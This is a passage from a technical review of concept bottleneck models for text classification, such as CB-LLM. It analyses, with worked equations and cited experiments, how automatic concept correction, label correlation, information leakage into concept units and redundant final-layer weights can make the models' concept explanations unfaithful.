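3. Two concepts of the same class keep their scores in the same texts, so the mean of their product is *pm*². Subtracting the product of their means gives the covariance:

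$$\mathrm{Cov}(T_i,T_j)=pm^2-p^2m^2=p(1-p)m^2$$

4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

$$\rho_{\text{same}}=\frac{(1-p)m^2}{(1-p)m^2+s^2}$$

Two concepts of different classes never keep their scores in the same text. Their product is always zero, so if the classes are equally large, the covariance is −*p*²*m*² and the correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{different}}=-\frac{pm^2}{(1-p)m^2+s^2}$$

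With four equal classes, *p* is 1/4. If *m* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, the correlation between two concepts of the same class rises from 0 to 0.0675/0.0775, or 0.87. For two concepts of different classes, it falls from 0 to −0.29. Both changes come entirely from differences between the classes. Among the sports articles alone, the corrected scores of the sports concepts are still independent.

The same numbers show what happens to a whole layer of 216 concepts. On a common scale, each concept has a variance of 1 and the total is 216. The largest principal components raise the concepts of some classes and lower those of others. The variance along each of them is

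$$1+53\times0.871+54\times0.290\approx62.8$$

Four classes allow three independent directions of this kind. The variance along each of the remaining 213 directions is only 1 − 0.871 = 0.129. The three large directions therefore carry 3 × 62.8/216, or about 87%, of the variance, and the effective number of directions is

$$D=\frac{216^2}{3\times62.8^2+213\times0.129^2}\approx3.9$$

Before ACC, the independent scores had an effective number of 216.

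The result depends mainly on the number of classes. The following table gives the result for three of the datasets, with the same *m* and *s* and classes of equal size.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Same-class correlation | Different-class correlation | Effective number after ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 208 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 1.5 |
| AG News | 4 | 216 | 0.87 | −0.29 | 3.9 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 476 | 0.89 | −0.07 | 16.2 |

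Real raw scores are not independent. If two AG News concepts of the same class already had a correlation of 0.5 within that class, ACC would raise their overall correlation to 0.94. The effect is weaker when the scores vary more relative to their mean. The idealised AG News targets have a redundancy of 0.43. Ranjbar and colleagues measured 0.275 in the units of a retrained CB-LLM, whose accuracy matches that of the original with ACC. A mean of about 1.3 standard deviations, instead of three, would lower the targets' redundancy to 0.275. Imperfect training could also explain the difference.

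### Why the units have to predict the class

The concept layer never receives the true class, so it can match these targets only by estimating the class from the text. This is easiest to see for a unit trained to minimise its squared error. Its best possible output is

$$g_j(x)=P\big(y=M(c_j)\mid x\big)\cdot\max\big(S_j(x),0\big)$$

The first factor is the probability, given the text, that it belongs to the concept's class. The second is the raw score without negative values. CB-LLM uses the cos cubed measure instead of squared error, so its units need not follow this formula exactly, but they have the same problem.

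The review of the forty-dollar ribs had a raw score of 0.30 for "overpriced". If the review is 90% likely to be positive given its text, the best output for "overpriced" is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. For a review with the same raw score that is 90% likely to be negative, the best output is 0.27, nine times as large, although both reviews match the concept equally well. The same class probability also multiplies the raw scores for "slow service" and every other negative concept, so all these units tend to rise and fall together. Each activation therefore carries information about the class beyond the unit's own concept, which is a form of leakage.

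Some of Sun and colleagues' examples fit this account. One Yelp reviewer complained that a $25 haircut now cost $32. The five concepts that contributed most to the prediction included the reasonable "excessive fees" but also "no valet service". For a review of a Cirque du Soleil show, the top five included "thorough examinations" and "quick and easy setup". A shared class factor would produce such lists, because it gives some activation to every concept of the predicted class that has a positive raw score. Poor embedding scores could also produce them, and there are too few examples to tell which explanation is right.

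### The case for ACC

Sun and colleagues introduced ACC because embedding scores don't always match human judgement. ACC removes wrong scores using each training text's true class, which is already known, so it needs no further queries to a language model. With a RoBERTa backbone, ACC raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average over the four datasets.

The argument is quite strong for news topics. A baseball report rarely discusses central bank policy, so a small positive score for that concept is probably a mistake. The class can also help separate opposites that an embedding confuses, such as "great humor" and "lack of humor or wit". The class is a weaker guide to individual concepts in reviews, because people often praise one thing and criticise another.

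The gain in accuracy is only weak evidence of the scores' quality, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the raw scores were random positive numbers with a mean of 0.3 and no relation to the texts. ACC would still set them to zero outside the right class. The output that minimizes squared error for each unit would then be 0.3 times the probability of its class. On AG News, the layer would consist of four class detectors, each copied 54 times under different names. It could classify articles about as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model, even though the names would be meaningless.

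CB-LLM's raw scores are better than random numbers, since the version without ACC also classifies texts well. A direct test of ACC would compare the scores with human concept labels before and after the correction. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate how well units matched their names, but for CB-LLM the raters saw only the version with ACC, so the ratings can't show whether the correction helped.

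### Whether the correlation reaches the units

Correlated labels matter only if training passes the correlation on to the network, which doesn't have to reproduce every pattern in its targets. The clearest experiment is in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023). Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher generated pictures of simple 3D objects so that they could control which shapes appeared together. They used six shapes as the concepts, and each dataset had 10,000 pictures containing two to four shapes each. They trained only the concept predictor, a small image network, and tested it on pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

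They first varied the correlation between two shapes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the torus stayed the same. Accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data.

Next, they trained models with each of the 15 pairs of shapes perfectly correlated in turn. When the torus and the icosphere always appeared together, the model was 99.5% accurate on the torus and 43.1% accurate on the icosphere, which is no better than guessing. The "icosphere" output had probably become a second torus detector. When the cube and the sphere were correlated, accuracy fell to 66.1% on the cube and 78.4% on the sphere. Accuracy could also fall on a shape outside the correlated pair. When the cube always appeared with a cone, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 80.7%.

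An ordinary test set can hide this failure. Heidemann and colleagues examined a model trained on half of the data with a correlation of 0.89 between the torus and the icosphere. Its accuracy looked good on test pictures with the same correlation, because one shape reliably indicated the other. They found the problem only when they separately examined pictures with just one of the two shapes, or removed a shape from a picture and checked whether the prediction changed.

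They found signs of the same problem in the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. For strongly correlated pairs of concepts, accuracy was lower on photographs that showed only one of the two. When they erased the bird's bill from one photograph, the model still predicted several features of the bill with high confidence.

In models trained on a single concept, giving more weight to pictures with only one of the correlated shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. ACC leaves fewer examples with only one of the correlated concepts. A sports article about a football club's profits could help to separate "company earnings" from "initial public offerings" because it mentions only the first. But both are business concepts, so ACC sets both scores to zero for a sports article.

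The idealised same-class correlation of 0.87 for AG News is close to 0.9, the level at which the icosphere began to fail. But 0.9 isn't an established threshold for text, because it came from one pair of shapes and changed with the amount of data even for that pair.

Raman and colleagues found that models don't always reproduce the relations between concepts. In one of their image datasets, each handwritten digit always had its own colour, so every digit concept was perfectly correlated with one colour concept. They tested a concept embedding model, a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For 13% of the concepts, the most similar vector did not belong to the matching digit or colour. This is compatible with the results on shapes, because a model can give two concepts different vectors and still predict them in the same pictures.

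The evidence for text is much less direct. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the list of concepts omits one that is related to the others. They embedded 28,000 news headlines, about 13,000 of them sarcastic, using DeBERTa. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier supplied the concepts of positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity (how far a headline is from neutral). Positive and negative sentiment were inversely correlated, but intensity was positively correlated with both.

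Parisini and colleagues trained one CBM to detect sarcasm from positive and negative sentiment alone and another from all three concepts. In these models, each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds recurring features in embeddings without labels, to get further directions for comparison. They call two concepts frustrated if a third direction is inconsistent with the relation between them. For example, positive and negative sentiment are frustrated if their directions are opposed but a third direction is similar to both.

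They measured similarity in two ways, one using ordinary angles and the other giving more weight to directions that affected a separate sarcasm classifier. On the weighted measure, which runs from 0 to 1, similarity for frustration averaged 0.045 without the intensity concept and 0.005 with it (*p* = 0.049). The ordinary measure showed no clear difference (*p* = 0.49). Accuracy was 72.8% without intensity and 80.5% with it (*p* = 0.058).

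This is weak evidence that the labels for one concept change how a text model represents the others. The comparison uses ten rounds of cross-validation that share most of their training data, so a *p*-value just below 0.05 means little. The 95% interval for the average of 0.045 also includes zero. In addition, the experiment compares the directions the models learned for their concepts and does not report how strongly the units' activations are correlated.

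## How a concept unit carries more than its concept

Two units can be correlated because their labels are. Leakage can also give the units information that the labels don't contain, because activations are usually finer-grained than labels.

Almost all the experiments on this kind of leakage used images, medical records or synthetic data, so we can infer little from their results about how much text models leak. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of input, because it requires only real-valued activations and a final layer fitted to them.

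### How an activation encodes the class

Suppose half of the overpriced reviews in a training set are positive and half negative, and all are labeled 1 for "overpriced". A unit without leakage might give all of them an activation of 0.9. If the model has no other concepts, it can predict their class no better than chance.

If the activation is 0.6 for the positive reviews and 0.9 for the negative ones, the unit still classifies all of these reviews correctly as overpriced, because both values are above 0.5. But a final layer with a weight of −20 and a constant of 15 computes 15 − 12 = 3 for the positive reviews and 15 − 18 = −3 for the negative ones. The logistic function turns these into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 that the review is positive. Reading the 0.6 as "a little overpriced" would be wrong, because the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 has nothing to do with the price.

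Joint training favors this code. If cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, measures both the concept error and the class error, lowering half of the activations from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the average concept error from 0.11 to 0.31. But the average class error falls from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to 0.05. The joint loss multiplies the concept error by λ, so the code lowers the total whenever λ is below about 3.2. Koh and colleagues used a much smaller λ, 0.01, for the birds.

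A finer code, with activations of 0.88 and 0.92, raises the average concept error even less. The error is almost exactly what it was at 0.9, so raising λ would hardly discourage such a code. But the final layer would need a weight of −150 to reach the same probabilities, so a penalty on large weights makes very fine codes harder to use.

The code can also involve several units. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values can't separate them. But if the activation for "fur" is slightly higher than the one for "tail" in cats and slightly lower in dogs, the final layer can identify the class by comparing the two.

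### The first demonstrations

Two papers from 2021 showed that this happens in trained models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reused the knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues and trained models that each had only one of the ten concepts. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. If a unit carried only its concept, the final layer should have no real advantage over the oracle.

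The jointly trained models were much more accurate than the oracle. Their root mean square error was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. The best jointly trained model used one concept and came close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten.

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, because the sequential and independent models had errors similar to the oracle's. But in their results, the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and the same error on the tenth, which suggests that sequential training was also partly to blame.

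Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then showed clear leakage in sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives the class. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test pictures, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. A classifier using these values could do no better than 50% accuracy, but the sequential model reached 69%.

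The concept predictor was trained without any examples of a four or a five, so its units for those digits can't have detected them. Their activations still varied from picture to picture, roughly following the main direction in which the pictures differed (the correlations were −0.72 and −0.67). That direction alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. The equivalent for text would be a "slow service" unit in a model for book reviews. Its activation should always be low, but it could still vary with the reviewer's tone, and the final layer could use that variation.

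A second experiment left one concept off the list. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the class was positive if at least two were true. For example, a reviewer might recommend a restaurant if at least two of the food, the service and the price are good, but the list leaves out the price. With only two concepts known, the best possible accuracy is 75%, because the two agree half of the time, which determines the class, and the rest of the time one has to guess.

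Mahinpei and colleagues report that a jointly trained model with just these two units was over 90% accurate. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two concepts. Each unit also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

Completing the list to include all three concepts reduced the problem, but each unit still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, even though the concepts were independent. Adding an unnamed third unit to the incomplete list didn't help much, because the unit did not reliably pick up the missing concept.

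### Predicting a concept and encoding only that concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these failures follow from the training objective itself. Training asks that a person be able to recover concept *c_j* from unit *z_j*. It doesn't ask that *z_j* contain nothing else. The second requirement is

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0$$

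Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that once the concept's value is known, the input *X* gives no further information about the unit's activation. An ordinary CBM has no term in its loss that enforces this. In the extreme case, a unit could store the entire input and still meet the training objective. For example, the first decimal place of the "overpriced" unit's activation could indicate whether the review complains about the price, and the later decimal places could encode the rest of the review.

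Real networks don't go that far, so Almudévar and colleagues measured how much extra information the networks keep. On five image datasets, they left some properties of the pictures off the concept list, then measured how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the true concept values already revealed.

On Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the omitted properties included the colours of the floor and wall. The CBM's concept layer reduced the uncertainty about these colours by 18.1%, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary network. On the bird photographs, the reduction was 3.8% for both networks. On Shapes3D, the CBM also reduced the uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 20.6%, although orientation was useless for the task, so leakage does not occur only because it lowers the class error.

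On Shapes3D, the CBM got every concept and every shape right. Two other versions, which pass only binary concept values to the final layer, also got every concept right but named the correct shape only 29.7% of the time. Most of the CBM's success must therefore have come from information outside its concepts. A list of the concepts that contributed most to its predictions would have explained the shape by properties that hardly determine it.

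The paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence. Concept training removed more than half of the information about the floor and wall colours, so it restricted the layer to some extent, but it removed nothing measurable on the birds. The removal seems to be a side effect, which is why Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that targets the extra information directly.

### Measuring leakage from the class and between concepts

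*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced separate scores for two kinds of leakage. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is extra information about the class, and interconcept leakage (ICL) is extra information that one unit carries about another. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which applies the scores to models that combine several kinds of input, gives formulas equivalent to these:

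$$\mathrm{CTL}_j=\frac{\big[\,I(a_j;y)-I(c_j;y)\,\big]_+}{H(y)}$$

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{jk}=\frac{\big[\,I(a_j;a_k)-I(c_j;c_k)\,\big]_+}{\sqrt{H(a_j)\,H(a_k)}}$$

Here *c* is the true value of a concept, *a* is the model's activation, and *H* is entropy, the total uncertainty about a quantity. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. A good concept should help to predict the class, and related concepts should share information, so the formula subtracts the information in the true values and counts only the excess as leakage.

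In the review example, suppose half of all reviews are positive and half of each class is overpriced, so the true value of "overpriced" carries no information about the class. The activation is 0.1 for reviews that aren't overpriced, 0.6 for overpriced positive ones and 0.9 for overpriced negative ones. It therefore reveals the class of the overpriced reviews, which are half of the total, but not of the rest. That makes 0.5 bits of information out of 1 bit of uncertainty, so CTL is 0.5.

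Suppose the model also has a "slow service" unit that uses the same three values in the same way, and that slow service is unrelated to both price and class. The true values of the two concepts then share no information, but the two units' activations share 0.25 bits because both depend on the class. ICL is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Leakage from the class has here also created leakage between the concepts.

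The ordinary correlation between these two units is only about 0.05, because most of the variation in each unit still comes from its own concept. A measure of redundancy would therefore barely detect the problem. Similarly, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each concept in a digit model from units assigned to other concepts, even though training had explicitly decorrelated the units. Low redundancy is therefore good evidence against collapse but weak evidence against leakage.

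On synthetic tables and images, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that the two scores, CTL and ICL, correlate with how well a model responds to interventions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four types of image model, with one training run each. An ordinary CBM had a CTL of 0.052 and an ICL of 0.012. A concept embedding model, whose vectors can hold more extra information, scored about twice as high on both (0.098 and 0.024).

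The lowest scores in that comparison, 0.002 and 0.000, belonged to an energy-based model. This model does not predict the class from its concepts, so its concept outputs did not need to carry information about the class. Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal layer of the same type of model and found that, on Shapes3D, it kept slightly more information about the omitted colours than an ordinary network did. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model predicts the class from the units that were scored.

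No one seems to have measured leakage yet in models that read only text. The "true" concept values for such a measurement have to come from an independent judgement of the text, preferably by people. In CB-LLM, the corrected concept scores used as training targets are unsuitable because ACC has already added class information to them. A unit that matched these scores perfectly would have a CTL of zero even though it carried a great deal of information about the class.

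Yes-or-no labels cause the opposite error. A review that calls a meal slightly expensive and one that calls it outrageously expensive both get the label 1. If the unit has a higher activation for the second review, it is representing the concept correctly, but CTL counts the difference as leakage because it also predicts the class. Graded labels would avoid this.

The subtraction can also miss leakage, because a unit could lose some of the class information that belongs to its concept and gain an equal amount from elsewhere, leaving CTL at zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by measuring *I*(*y*; *a* | *c*), the information that the activations add about the class when the binary concept values are known.

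*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a test that doesn't require estimating mutual information. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first, then trains two linear classifiers on the first few concepts. One classifier uses the true values and the other uses the model's activations. If the activations give a better F1 score, they must contain information about the class that the true values don't. The test would work on restaurant reviews with human concept labels, such as those in CEBaB.

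### Whether a unit responds to the right part of the input

A problem related to leakage is that a concept unit can rely on parts of the input that its concept doesn't describe. Margeloiu and colleagues used integrated gradients and similar methods to map which pixels affected each unit in the bird models. The "wing pattern" unit responded to the whole bird, and the "leg color" unit did not focus on the leg. Independent training didn't prevent this. The researchers caution that such maps may be poorly suited to concept units.

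Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the same question by changing the pictures. They call the smallest set of features that fully determines a concept its local region. A unit respects locality if changes outside that region leave it alone. They used three tests:

- **Adversarial changes.** A program searches for the change outside the local region that moves the unit the most.
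- **Realistic changes.** The program compares real examples that share the concept's true value but differ in other respects, and records the largest difference in the unit's activation.
- **Masking.** The program blacks out the concept's own region, then the region of an unrelated concept, and compares the effects.

The first test used pictures of triangles and squares in fixed positions. The shapes were independent of each other, so the models had no shortcut to learn. All the models reached perfect concept accuracy, yet adversarial changes elsewhere in the picture moved the activations by an average of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In networks with seven layers, the average was above 0.9.

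Adversarial changes can produce pictures that would never occur in practice. The realistic test gave a milder result. When training included half of the available concept combinations, the largest difference was about 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for birds and everyday scenes. More varied training data reduced the difference.

Masking showed the clearest failure on real photographs. Blacking out the relevant part of a bird changed the concept unit's activation by 0.113, compared with 0.107 for an irrelevant part. The gap was wider on everyday scenes, at 0.144 against 0.095. In one bird example, hiding the tail did not change the prediction for tail colour, presumably because the model could infer it from the body and head.

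Raman and colleagues also prove that a concept predictor can be accurate without using its own concept at all. Suppose that a model already predicts several other concepts perfectly. Each of *s* clues among them occurs in at least a share β of the examples, and when it occurs, the concept in question has a particular value with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that looks only at the other concepts has an error of at most

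$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With five clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the bound is about 0.08. The second term is the chance that no clue is present if the clues occur independently. Near-synonyms tend to occur together, so the bound is too optimistic for a list full of them. The argument still applies directly to text. With a long list of restaurant complaints, a unit could predict "slow service" quite well from cold food and rude staff, without using anything the review says about waiting.

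A concept unit can more easily carry information beyond its concept when the concept labels depend only on the class. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) trained models on chest X-rays in which every image of a class had the same concept labels. The units all responded to nearly the same parts of the image. Koh and colleagues likewise gave every bird of a species the same attributes. ACC makes text labels depend more on the class, although its scores still vary between texts of the same class.

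The masking test would be easy to run on text. Deleting the sentence about the forty-dollar plate should lower the score for "overpriced", and deleting the sentence about the ribs should not. But the part that bears on a concept is harder to isolate in text than in a photograph. "We stayed until closing" is unrelated to price on its own, but after a complaint about the bill it suggests the complaint was mild.

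### Whether binary values prevent leakage

One remedy is to round each activation to 0 or 1 before the final layer. Activations of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, so the final layer can no longer use the difference between them. Havasi and colleagues call a model that does this a hard CBM, as opposed to a soft one, and state that it avoids leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* takes the same view. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) argues instead that leakage still happens with binary values, but more weakly.

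The disagreement is easier to settle for a single unit than for a whole layer. A binary unit that always matches its concept's true value can't contain anything extra, so a binary unit can leak only if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the "overpriced" unit in the example above is 1 only for overpriced negative reviews, which is roughly what rounding would give in a model trained with ACC. Its CTL is then about 0.31, lower than the soft unit's 0.5 but far from zero. However, it gets 25% of the reviews wrong, so comparing it with human labels would expose the problem, whereas the soft unit scored perfectly on that check.

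Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a whole layer of concepts with no meaning. Each concept recorded only which side of a random plane a picture of a digit fell on, and the task was again to tell odd from even. With 100 such concepts, the true binary values gave 78% accuracy and the soft activations gave 92%. Rounding therefore removed much of the useful information, but the binary values still described the picture well enough to beat chance easily. The true values themselves contain this information, so it isn't leakage in the sense of CTL. Good accuracy with binary values therefore doesn't show that a list of concepts explains the class.

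Binary values can also lower accuracy. Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft models on the bird dataset, counting the concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
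| Hard, each concept predicted with the help of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third row is the best evidence of leakage in the table, since the model classified most species correctly while almost never getting all the concepts right. The advantage of the hard models is more difficult to interpret. The models in the first and fourth rows both have concept predictors trained on the concept labels alone, so leakage can't explain the gap between 48.1% and 68.0%. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, which may explain the gap. The hard models also had a more flexible final layer.

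The concept list for these birds was complete. When a list is incomplete, a hard model can't recover the missing information through its activations, as in the 29.7% result on Shapes3D. Concept lists for text are rarely complete, so designers have a strong incentive to keep soft values.

Text Bottleneck Models come closest to the hard design, because GPT-4 chooses from a short set of answers for each concept. GPT-4 isn't trained on the task's class labels, so training doesn't reward it for encoding the class in its answers. But it reads the whole review before each answer. If an enthusiastic review makes it more likely to answer "positive" about service that the reviewer never mentioned, these labelling errors carry information about the class, and a final layer fitted to the answers can use it.

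## How the final layer spreads a decision over many units

Correlated labels and leakage can both leave a concept layer with many units that carry nearly the same information. Many different sets of final-layer weights then give the same predictions, and the training data provides no basis for choosing between them. Because each unit's contribution depends on its weight, these sets can give different explanations for the same prediction.

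### Weights that the data can't determine

Suppose the review model has two units, "overpriced" and "poor value", whose activations are always equal. If both activations are *a* and the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the two units together contribute

$$w_1a+w_2a=(w_1+w_2)\,a$$

Only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. The table below shows three pairs of weights that add up to −2, for a review in which both activations are 0.9. The L2 penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

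| Weights | Contributions | Total | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | −0.9 and −0.9 | −1.8 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 and 0 | −1.8 and 0 | −1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| −5 and +3 | −4.5 and +2.7 | −1.8 | 17 | 8 |

All three models classify every review identically, but their weights suggest different explanations. "Poor value" looks irrelevant when the weights are −2 and 0, but looks like a reason to call the review positive when they are −5 and +3.

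Real units are rarely identical, but a strong correlation has almost the same effect. Moving an amount δ of weight from one unit to the other changes the logit (the sum that the logistic function turns into a probability) by δ times the difference between the two activations. If both activations have standard deviation σ and their correlation is *r*, the standard deviation of this change is

$$\delta\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

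If σ = 0.2, moving a weight of 1 from one unit to the other typically changes the logit by 0.28 when the units are uncorrelated, but by only 0.06 when their correlation is 0.95. A change of 0.06 moves a probability near one half by less than two percentage points. The fit to the data therefore depends little on how the weight is divided, and the penalty largely determines the split.

An L2 penalty divides weight equally among identical units. For *n* identical units with a total weight of *W*, the penalty is smallest when each unit has a weight of *W*/*n*, which gives a penalty of *W*²/(2*n*). Each near-synonym added to the concept list lowers the penalty further and leaves each unit with a smaller weight.

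An L1 penalty is the same for every split in which all the weights have the same sign, so the table shows a 2 for weights of −1 and −1 and also for weights of −2 and 0. If the units are exactly identical, the result depends on details of the fitting program, such as its starting weights. If they are nearly identical, a unit with slightly larger activations or slightly less noise tends to get most of the weight. Training on a different sample of texts could shift most of the weight to another unit, producing an equally accurate model whose explanations name a different concept.

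### Fifty identical units

Suppose that fifty identical units together produce a logit of 4 for the positive class, which gives a probability of 0.982, and that nothing else affects the prediction. Under an L2 penalty each unit contributes 0.08, so removing one unit lowers the logit to 3.92.

| Units removed | Remaining logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 3.92 | 0.981 |
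| 10 | 3.20 | 0.961 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 0.881 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

The prediction depends entirely on the fifty units as a group, but removing any one of them lowers the probability by only about 0.001.

Suppose instead that fitting with an L1 penalty puts all the weight on one of the fifty units. Removing that unit lowers the probability to 0.5, while removing all the others doesn't change it. The activations, their correlations and the prediction are the same as when the weight is spread over all fifty units, so the correlations within a concept layer can't show whether the prediction depends on one unit or on fifty.

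Ablation can show whether the final layer spreads a decision over many units or relies on one. When all units have equal weight, removing any ten lowers the probability by 0.021. When one unit has all the weight, removing the ten strongest lowers the probability by 0.482. Ten units drawn at random include that unit a fifth of the time, so removing them lowers the probability by 0.096 on average. The ablation gap, which is the difference between targeted and random removal, is therefore 0 with equal weights and 0.386 with all the weight on one unit.

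The probability in the table is stable partly because the logistic function is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1. If other evidence had brought the total logit down to 0, removing the same ten units would lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.31 instead of from 0.982 to 0.961. When a model is very confident, a small drop in probability is therefore weaker evidence that it uses the units as a group.

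CB-LLM's final layer uses an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and gives 99% of the weight to L1. If fifty units are identical, the small L2 part makes their weights equal. But if the activations are near 1 and the logit stays at 4, a single unit with activations about 4% larger than the rest gets all the weight. When units are strongly correlated, CB-LLM's explanations could therefore look short and decisive even though many other concepts would have worked just as well.

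### Accurate predictions from untrained units

A large concept layer can support accurate predictions even if its units mean nothing. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proved this for models with linear concept and final layers. The theorem compares a linear classifier on the full embedding with one that uses only *k* untrained units with random weights.

Let *z* be an embedding of *d* numbers. An ordinary linear classifier computes *w*·*z* + *b*. Each of the *k* random units computes the dot product of *z* with its own random direction, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of the results. The final layer can therefore reproduce any *w* that is a weighted sum of the *k* random directions.

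Those directions span a *k*-dimensional slice of the *d*-dimensional space. On average, the slice contains a share *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*, so a share 1 − *k*/*d* is missing. If λ_max is the largest variance of the embedding along any direction, the average squared error of the best final layer is at most

$$E(k)\le\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2\qquad\text{for }k<d$$

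and it is zero once *k* reaches *d*. By then the random directions span the whole space, and the final layer can recover the original classifier exactly.

The standard version of RoBERTa has embeddings of 768 numbers. The bound is 72% of its starting value with 216 random units, the number CB-LLM has for AG News, and 38% with 476, the number it has for DBpedia. The theorem doesn't cover CB-LLM itself, which retrains the backbone and sets negative activations to zero. The theorem also gives an upper limit on the error of a logit, and the loss in classification accuracy can be much smaller.

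A single random unit is nearly useless, because it captures only about 1/*d* of the classifier. The accuracy comes from combining many of them, each with its own weight. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose limiting how many units the final layer may use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{W_{ij}\ne0\}$$

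Here *C* is the number of classes and *W_ij* is the weight of unit *j* for class *i*. Despite its name, the measure counts weights, not the effective number of directions in the activations. To reach a chosen value, they start with a very strong sparsity penalty, relax it step by step, and then remove the smallest weights.

They tested the idea only on images. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an untrained layer of 1,024 units came close to the best accuracy when the final layer could use many of them. With an average of five weights per class, the same untrained layer reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for their own model, VLG-CBM, which learns its concepts from an object detector's labels. On the bird photographs, the untrained layer reached 25.4% and VLG-CBM reached 60.4%.

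Those results used CLIP, a general model of images and text, as the backbone. The limit of five was much less effective with a different backbone for the birds. The untrained layer reached 68.9%, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM and 53.5% for Label-free CBM, an image model trained with the same cos cubed measure as CB-LLM. The backbone probably separated the species so well that even a few random directions were informative. A low NEC therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy comes from meaningful concepts.

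The limit can also hide redundancy. In the model with fifty identical units, NEC is 50 under an L2 penalty and can be 1 under an L1 penalty, although the concept layer is the same. ACC creates a similar risk for text. If each of the 54 sports units in CB-LLM mostly detects sports articles, one unit per topic would give good accuracy with an NEC of 1, and the other 53 sports names would not appear in the explanation.

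NEC is more convincing as a check on whether a short explanation is complete. Srivastava and colleagues took four models trained on the birds, kept only the five largest weights for each species, and counted how often the predicted species changed. It changed for 49% of photographs with Label-free CBM, 81% with LaBo and 98% with LM4CV. LaBo and LM4CV are two more image models with concepts written by a language model. For these three models, a list of the top five concepts would have left out much of what determined the predictions. With VLG-CBM, the predicted species changed for only 0.12% of photographs, but its final layer already averaged five weights per species, so there was almost nothing to remove.

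### Concepts made of random letters

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the same problem with trained layers whose concept names were deliberately useless. One list contained 2,500 random strings of letters, and another contained words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. The layers classified photographs from ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals.

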